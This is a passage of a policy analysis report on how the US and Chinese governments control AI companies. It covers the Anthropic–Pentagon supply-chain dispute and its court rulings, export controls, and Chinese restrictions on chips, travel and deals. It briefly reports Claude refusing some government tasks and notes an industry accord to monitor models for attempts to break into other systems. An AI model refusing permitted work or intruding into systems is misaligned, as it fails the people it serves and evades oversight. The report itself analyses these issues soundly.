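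The written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that a hostile supplier could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic kept its two limits and sued on March 9. It had to file in two courts because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while its other claims began in a trial court in California.

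By then Anthropic was already losing business because of the orders. More than a hundred corporate customers had asked what the designation meant for them, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut this estimate. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors threatened Anthropic far more than losing the military as a customer.

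### What Judge Lin struck down

Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled against all three on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. For two years the government had used Claude under similar limits, praised it and recorded no supply chain concerns. The punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement, and in his announcement Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

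The designation did not fit the statute either. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth also skipped required steps. The Department's regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but his letters to the committees only asserted that they would not.

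The Department changed its account of the danger during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model running on the Department's systems. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that.

The government's other actions made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. In April the government discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding software flaws, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

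Anthropic won almost everything, but Lin rejected its argument, based on the steel seizure case of 1952, that Trump had no authority at all to tell every agency to stop using its products. She held that the company had not shown that he had clearly exceeded his powers. Trump's order was unlawful because of its purpose and the lack of notice, so another president might lawfully give a similar order for a better reason. Lin also did not make the Pentagon a customer again. Lin (2026) had already made clear in the March order that the Department was free to move to other AI providers.

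Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic had the weakest defence. The government conceded that no statute authorised it, but never withdrew it.

### What the D.C. Circuit upheld

Anthropic did much worse in Washington, where a panel of three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The text of the order, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), already named Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation.

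The D.C. Circuit issued the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates the product's design by training Claude not to do certain things. Only Anthropic's conduct mattered under the statute, though Katsas remarked that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

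According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The Department could therefore reasonably worry that a weapon system that depended on Claude might "fail to engage".

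Lin had considered similar evidence and thought it weak. The refusals she considered happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over an operation, one Anthropic executive asked a question, and Amodei then confirmed that the company did not object.

Katsas also accepted that no milder measure would be enough. Anthropic had said that the Department could end the contract without labelling the company a security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority preferred a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude, and doubted that the label had done much damage, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion.

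### Henderson's dissent and the Pentagon's best argument

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to hostile or deceptive acts, because the words before "otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA are about sabotage and malicious changes. Judges often use the specific items in a list to interpret a general phrase at the end of it. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must give way to the secretary or risk being called a threat to national security.

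Lawyers who advise contractors have given examples of how widely the supply chain risk designation might apply. National Law Review suggests that it could cover a software company because the company can cut off customers who don't pay their bills. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether it could cover a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. The Pentagon may never designate such companies, but they would have trouble stopping it in court if it did.

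Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Only one, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer also criticised Lin's decision, arguing that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

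Thayer's concern is serious, since an officer cannot renegotiate a contract during an attack. But it is mainly a reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could do that. The Department replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that existing rules seem to cover it.

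### Why the courts could differ

| Point | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Whose actions count | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Hostile motive | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Milder measures | Hegseth never properly considered them | Hegseth could reasonably reject them |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Could come afterwards, because of the urgency |
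| Cause of the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation in force |

Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the two are worded differently. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported in early September that the government had asked the judges to treat the two matters separately, arguing that the designations were distinct actions under different laws.

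The courts' conclusions about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, at the end of the same dispute. Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet, and found that it had not proved this. The D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its designation, partly because the Department had tolerated that advocacy for years.

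Each court was probably partly right. Given Hegseth's January order, the Pentagon would very likely have stopped buying Claude over the contract terms alone. But a disagreement over terms does not usually end with every defence contractor being banned from dealing with an American company. Anger at Amodei's public statements explains that ban better than the contract terms do.

### Where the case stands

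On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued in its petition that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

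Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives this one a better chance than most because one judge dissented and a court in California disagreed. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and expects a rehearing. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated other kinds of threat.

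Defence contractors currently may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may use it. A later National Law Review article reports that Lin's permanent injunction remains in force and that nothing further has happened in California.

The FASCSA ban covers products that contractors use "as part of the performance" of a contract, but it is unclear whether that includes, for example, an accounting tool built on Claude. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. If many do, the result will be part of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

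### The June export control order

In June 2026, an export control order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models, offline. According to De Mooy's account of the government's AI framework, the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

The US government can impose export controls on commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without declaring an emergency or seeking a vote in Congress. These controls formally restrict only foreigners' access, but they can lead a company to switch a model off for everyone.

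Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand in February but complied with this order, perhaps partly because the penalties were different. A company that turns down a contract term loses the contract, while a deliberate breach of export controls can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

The courts could hardly have ended the June shutdown sooner. Lin acted quickly in March, issuing her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued, but she delayed its effect for another week. If Anthropic had sued on the first day of the June shutdown and a judge had worked at the same speed, the order would have taken effect on day 24, but the models were back after 19 days.

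A lawsuit would also have been harder to win, since a company can usually challenge export controls only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's free speech claim succeeded in California largely because Trump and Hegseth had insulted the company on social media while punishing it. A judge has much less evidence to support such a claim when officials give only a national security reason.

### Voluntary reviews and the September accord

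Trump took a gentler approach to the industry as a whole. In Executive Order 14409, also from June, he asked developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. The administration was worried about models that can find old, overlooked flaws in important software. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that participation is voluntary and that the order does not let officials prohibit a release.

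Officials finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not disclose its contents, which makes it hard to judge how voluntary the reviews are. A company could agree to a reviewer's request to delay or change a model without anyone outside knowing. A developer that had seen Anthropic's models go offline in June would have a reason to agree, even though it had a legal right to refuse.

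On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, executives of six leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called this "self-policing", and that the accord says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

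The accord gives the government no veto and no say in what a company trains, but it commits the signatories to meet regularly and set standards together. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust problems, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle even to modest cooperation between the companies.

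On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The week before, he had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Four officials lead the force: the director of national intelligence, the head of the government's personnel office, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, who had called Anthropic a hostile party in his memorandum. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. So far the force can coordinate agencies but has no known authority over companies.

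### The FTC's demands

The FTC has used its existing authority over companies to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

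An inquiry like this might give the government more lasting influence than the accord. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so the voluntary commitments of September may be enforceable. It often settles cases with orders that bind a company for up to 20 years. This inquiry has not yet led to such an order against an AI developer. The agency may have good reasons to investigate, since OpenAI's agents have caused real incidents. But its chairman now investigates the leading laboratories while helping to run the president's AI policy, so a company might find it hard to treat the two roles as separate.

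### Halting a model and running a laboratory

These events look reassuring if the main worry is that a president could force a company to serve him. Anthropic kept its two limits, grew more valuable, and persuaded a judge to stop the measure that threatened it most. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and he had little need to, because OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. As long as several companies sell good models, officials can look for another supplier when one refuses, rather than forcing it to comply.

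But competition protected Anthropic much more than it restrained the government. When a refusal only moves the work to another company, it doesn't settle what the military can do with AI. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Leung found a similar pattern in cryptography, where some companies resisted the government in public while others quietly cooperated.

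The events are much less reassuring about limits on the government's power to stop a company. Trump's order removed Claude from many agencies within days, and the export control order led to two leading models being withdrawn from all users. Lin's injunction could not take effect until five weeks after Trump's order. The FASCSA designation has been in force continuously for nine months. Congress was also a weak check, because the committees that received Hegseth's letters did not ask him for more information.

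The executive branch can therefore already halt a leading American model at short notice without a new law, at least for a few weeks. The evidence is a single shutdown of one company's models, and a longer shutdown would have given customers, investors and judges more time to react.

Halting a model gives the government far less control than running the laboratory that built it. The government did not use any of these orders to decide which model a company would train next or how it would divide its chips between projects. It also did not use them to bring the weights, researchers or data centres of different developers under one command. The government tried and failed to force Anthropic to change its terms, and it got what it wanted elsewhere by offering a contract.

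The D.C. Circuit's ruling comes closest to giving officials influence over research. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, a company that wants defence work has a reason not to train its models to refuse such tasks. Anthropic could ignore that pressure because it earns most of its money from private customers. A developer that depended on the Pentagon, as most aerospace companies do, would have found it much harder to ignore.

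## What the Chinese government has done to AI companies

Most of the Chinese government's known orders to AI companies are prohibitions. Officials have told them not to release models, buy foreign chips, sell themselves to foreigners or send key staff abroad without permission. The US government has also been better at stopping companies than at making them act. The main difference is that Anthropic publicly refused a US demand and then sued, while no leading Chinese developer is known to have done either. The evidence on China is also weaker, because ministries rarely explain such orders and much of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources.

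### The action against internet companies

Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma created out of Alibaba, planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. It was selling about $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest listing in history. On November 2, nine days after Ma criticised regulators in a speech, four agencies summoned him. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

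A campaign of about two years followed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) lists antitrust investigations, record fines and state bodies taking board seats among the government's methods.

| Company | What officials did | Main legal basis | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Suspended its listing in November 2020; fined it 7.1 billion yuan ($1 billion) in July 2023 | Listing rules, then financial and consumer laws | Reorganised its business; Ma gave up control |
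| Alibaba | Fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021 | Anti-Monopoly Law | Accepted the fine and promised to comply |
| Didi, a ride-hailing company | Ordered its app out of Chinese app stores in July 2021, four days after its US listing; fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) a year later | Cybersecurity and data laws | Left the New York Stock Exchange and accepted the fine |
| Meituan, a food delivery company | Fined it 3.4 billion yuan ($530 million) in October 2021 | Anti-Monopoly Law | Accepted the fine and changed its contracts |

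The companies could afford the fines. Alibaba's fine was 4% of its 2019 sales in China. Its shareholders lost far more, because its New York shares fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022. But China's Covid lockdowns, its weak economy and the risk that US exchanges would expel Chinese companies also contributed to the fall.

In a Harvard Business School working paper, Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu tried to separate the effect of regulation from these other causes. They compared industries covered by the new antitrust guidelines for internet platforms with other industries, before and after the guidelines appeared. They found that the guidelines reduced entrepreneurship, although antitrust policy is partly meant to help new companies compete.

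The campaign is good evidence that the leadership can make rich private companies obey at great cost to their owners. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership can direct frontier research, because officials needed no technical expertise to tell Alibaba to stop demanding exclusive deals from merchants.

### Registration and content tests

Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the internet regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to Singer and Sheehan.

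Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as subversion, discrimination and false information. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Another 500 questions cover subjects such as China's political system and history that the model should normally answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

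Developers comply because they would otherwise lose the Chinese market. But some of the government's content rules are too vague to enforce. Singer and Sheehan give the example of a duty to "actively transmit positive energy" in the rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules did have some practical effects, such as making platforms add a switch to turn recommendations off.

The government also loses control over content once a company publishes the weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

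These rules affect only the last stage of training, when a developer teaches a model how to answer.

### Permission to buy Nvidia chips

Chinese officials have influenced research more directly by limiting purchases of foreign chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In December, President Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of each sale, but the Chinese government held up the purchases.

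The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, must approve every order for Nvidia's H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval in January to buy more than 400,000 between them. In mid-July, a US official told Congress that only a very small number had shipped.

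That month Chinese officials eased the restrictions. They told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel) reports that ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, and that a few other companies could soon get similar deliveries. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who considered this a temporary measure to help companies train their models, with self-sufficiency still the long-term aim.

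An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the two deliveries came to about 20,000 H100-equivalents. If ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for the whole country is roughly right, the deliveries added less than 1% to China's total. The approximately 500,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock, mostly for Chinese customers, would have added about 18%.

Officials wanted companies to put most of their H200s in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. But Tom's Hardware calculates that servers for all 500,000 chips would need about 625 megawatts, while all of Hong Kong's data centres have about 581. Permission to use the chips in Hong Kong was therefore not much better than a refusal for most of them.

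This is some of the best evidence that China's AI companies answer to the state. Goel writes that most still train on Nvidia chips, so they had strong commercial reasons to buy H200s, yet they waited for permission. However, they could also rent foreign chips abroad, and waiting would have harmed them much more if they had had no other way to train their models.

### Limits on travel

Singer and Sheehan cite reports from early 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to recruit its staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States.

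In 2026 the advice became a requirement for some of them. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story, reports that selected founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval for any trip abroad. Some previously only had to report their plans. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

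By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval for even short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The government has not confirmed these limits, and it is unclear how many people they cover.

The legal basis for some exit bans is public. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) describes State Council rules in force since September 15. These allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

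Researchers can do little if officials refuse them permission to travel, since those officials also control the border. But researchers who expect such limits may leave China early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. If many did, the policy would weaken the industry it is meant to protect.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, a start-up that began in Wuhan and Beijing, became famous in March 2025 for an AI agent that could do market research and write software. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer and closed its Chinese operations. Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion.

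On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). On April 27 the NDRC prohibited the deal and told the parties to withdraw from it. Crellin (2026) describes the decision as a one-line statement (*China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

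According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the government probably undid the deal using its 2021 measures on the security review of foreign investment. Export and data rules could not undo a change of ownership. An antitrust review would have been slow and would have required officials to show harm to competition and publish their reasons. The 2021 measures had none of these drawbacks, and this was the first time officials had used them to undo a completed deal.

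These measures apply to investments in China, but Manus was a Singaporean company by then. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) argues that Chinese regulators looked at where the technology, founders and data had come from, not where the company was headquartered.

Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" (MLex, *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns*, 2026), but it obeyed the order to unwind it. On August 11 Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and would soon be independent again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*). Some user data from after the purchase also had to be deleted.

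Neither company could have achieved much in a Chinese court, because the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. The US government can also block foreign takeovers, but companies have slightly more protection there. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its wind farms, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

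China also had power over the people and companies involved. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. Customers in China, mostly advertisers, provided about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. The government could therefore undo a deal between an American company and a Singaporean one, but it would have far less influence over an AI company with no Chinese founders, staff or customers.

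### Talks about foreign access to Chinese models

In the summer of 2026 the government considered limits on what Chinese developers could offer foreigners. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, describes meetings that the commerce ministry led with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. NDRC officials also attended.

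Chinese officials discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, including models the companies had not yet released. One source said officials also talked about making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology, and about restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Officials had not decided whether to introduce any limits or how broad to make them.

Two of the sources said the authorities were worried that the United States might use Claude Mythos to attack Chinese software. The US government had just restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, so the Chinese government was considering a similar policy.

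### The October export proposal

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, including 23 in AI. *技术出口目录修订* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. The bans mainly cover certain tools for cyberattacks, agents for highly sensitive systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category of data.

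The core technology of a large model, such as its weights and source code, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

Models trained on "important data", a category below core data, would also need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, suggests that the 2-trillion-parameter limit applies only to these models. But Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists important data as a separate trigger, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal agree. Both law firms go through the draft in detail, so their reading is probably correct. A model with 2 trillion parameters would then need a licence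 whatever its training data.

A company training a model on 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations. This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a combined 4 × 10¹⁸ per second. As training runs grow, more models will pass the limits on operations and parameters. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

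The ranking condition adjusts automatically because it applies to the best models of the day, but it can give odd results. A model can drop several places within months, so it might need a licence in September and not in December.

Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how it offers the model abroad:

| What the company does with a restricted model | How the draft treats it |
|---|---|
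| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No export licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

In its full statement, reproduced by IT之家, the commerce ministry said companies could export under an automatic licence essentially as soon as they filed. It also said it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft. The draft was much milder for open-weight models than some of the ideas from the summer. Lobbying may have softened it, as it did the generative AI rules in 2023, but nobody outside the talks knows what the companies asked for.

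The government has not issued a final rule. The comment period ended on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on December 3. However, since October 16 companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites an October 22 announcement by a state television account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad.

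The draft also did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although the model is well above the parameter limit. So far the government has used the new system more to monitor exports than to prevent them. But if the draft becomes law, officials could restrict future open-weight releases simply by withdrawing the automatic licences. They could probably do this quickly, and developers would be unlikely to win a court case against it.

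### Rival developers and duplicated projects

Dozens of Chinese companies are developing similar AI models, which a government that closely directed the industry would probably not want. The companies compete for the same researchers, chips and customers, and sometimes cut prices so far that they lose money.

Provinces and cities also duplicate each other's work. Singer and Sheehan describe how local governments responded to the 2017 national AI plan with their own strategies, research parks and subsidies, each hoping to become a national centre. Many did the same after DeepSeek's success in 2025, despite heavy debts. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. The national "AI+" initiative, which promotes AI throughout the economy, encouraged these efforts without assigning clear tasks to different ministries.

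In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained about such duplication, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Officials know that supporting the leadership's favourite industries can help their careers, so they may compete to do so even when Xi would prefer them not to.

Some of the money went into data centres that hardly anyone used. In March 2025, Caiwei Chen wrote in MIT Technology Review that China had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the newly built capacity was idle. Many of the data centres were in remote regions or had chips that did not suit customers' needs. Demand for AI has grown a lot since then, so the 80% figure is probably out of date.

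China's best developers were short of chips while this capacity sat idle. A central planner with full control could have moved useful chips to them or built fewer data centres in the wrong places. The national computing network that RAND described is an attempt to fix this by pooling capacity after local governments and companies have built it.

### Companies' own aims

The leading companies also have aims that Beijing emphasises less. In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, Lu (2026) writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and that the state concentrates on applications, infrastructure and coordination and leaves room for several technical approaches. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that he wanted to go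 beyond AGI to superintelligence.

The difference is smaller than Lu suggests. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, though it can also mean general-purpose AI. The companies are therefore putting much more emphasis on one of the leadership's lesser aims, rather than defying the leadership.

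### Is there a single state-run project?

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an American programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. One argument for such a programme is that China might already have its own.

China has state-backed AI laboratories, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. They have trained large models and employ many good researchers. But they are separate institutions, and private companies have built all of China's best-known recent models.

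A secret government AI project is hard to rule out. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government programme had built a prototype machine for making advanced chips, with Huawei coordinating companies and research institutes across the country. Outsiders had known little about the programme. Beijing could try something similar for AI models.

The way officials distributed Nvidia chips is strong evidence against a single project, at least in the summer of 2026. The NDRC had to approve every H200 order, so it could have sent all the new chips to one laboratory, but it gave about the same number to the rivals ByteDance and Tencent and considered similar deliveries to other companies. A secret project could have used smuggled or Chinese chips, but a government that wanted to concentrate its resources would be unlikely to divide the best legal supply so evenly.

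### An attempt to influence how a model was trained

There is one reported case of officials trying to influence frontier research itself. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after DeepSeek's success with R1, the authorities encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Huawei chips, but ran into repeated technical problems, even with Huawei engineers helping at its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, but still planned to run the model on Huawei's.

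DeepSeek apparently did what officials wanted, but the attempt failed because the chips and their software were not good enough. Officials may succeed later, when Huawei's products are better, and DeepSeek's help in improving them makes this more likely.

The Chinese government's power to stop companies from doing things is therefore much better documented than its power to direct frontier research. Officials have cancelled a listing, undone a takeover, held up chip purchases and restricted researchers' travel, and the companies complied almost every time. The evidence that officials direct research is limited to one reported attempt to change how a company trained a model, along with subsidies and general encouragement. Nobody has reported an order that moved researchers and chips from several companies into one laboratory, or that told a developer to give up its own research plan for the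 state's, either of which would be much stronger evidence.

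## How policy has fared when leaders changed

The Chinese and American governments have both changed their AI policies several times since 2017, often without a change of leader. This counts against the argument that China is best placed to centralise control over AI, which assumes that Chinese policies last longer than American ones because Xi Jinping, who has led the country since 2012, faces no election.

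| Years | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Trump restricts sales to Huawei (2019) | National AI plan (July 2017); few rules |
| 2020–2021 | Trump extends the Huawei limits to foreign chipmakers; Biden keeps them | Action against internet companies begins |
| 2022 | Biden limits China's access to advanced chips (October) | Rules on recommendation algorithms (March) |
| 2023 | Biden tightens the chip limits and signs an order on AI (October) | Strict draft rules on generative AI (April); milder final rules (July) |
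| 2024 | Biden adds limits on advanced memory (December) | Officials put off a general AI law and announce the "AI+" initiative |
| 2025 | Biden issues a worldwide chip rule (January); Trump drops it and the AI order, then twice loosens chip limits | DeepSeek's success; rules on labelling AI content; closer watch over leading researchers |
| 2026 | Trump asks for early access to new models (June) and limits the rental of chips to Chinese companies (November); Democrats win Congress | Prohibition of the Manus deal (April); wider travel limits; draft export controls (October) |

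### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its strictest part used the Defense Production Act to require any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training, the model's safety test results and how the company protected the weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

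Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of many Biden orders he revoked, on a wide range of subjects. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* counts 91 revoked in January and February alone, 67 of them through a single order, and calls this unprecedented in modern times. A president can revoke such orders in a day because Congress never voted on them.

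Some of Biden's policy outlasted the order. His AI Safety Institute is still testing models, though WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has reappeared in a bill before Congress and in China's draft export controls. By June 2026, Trump himself was asking developers to let the government examine new models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach.

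### Chip export rules

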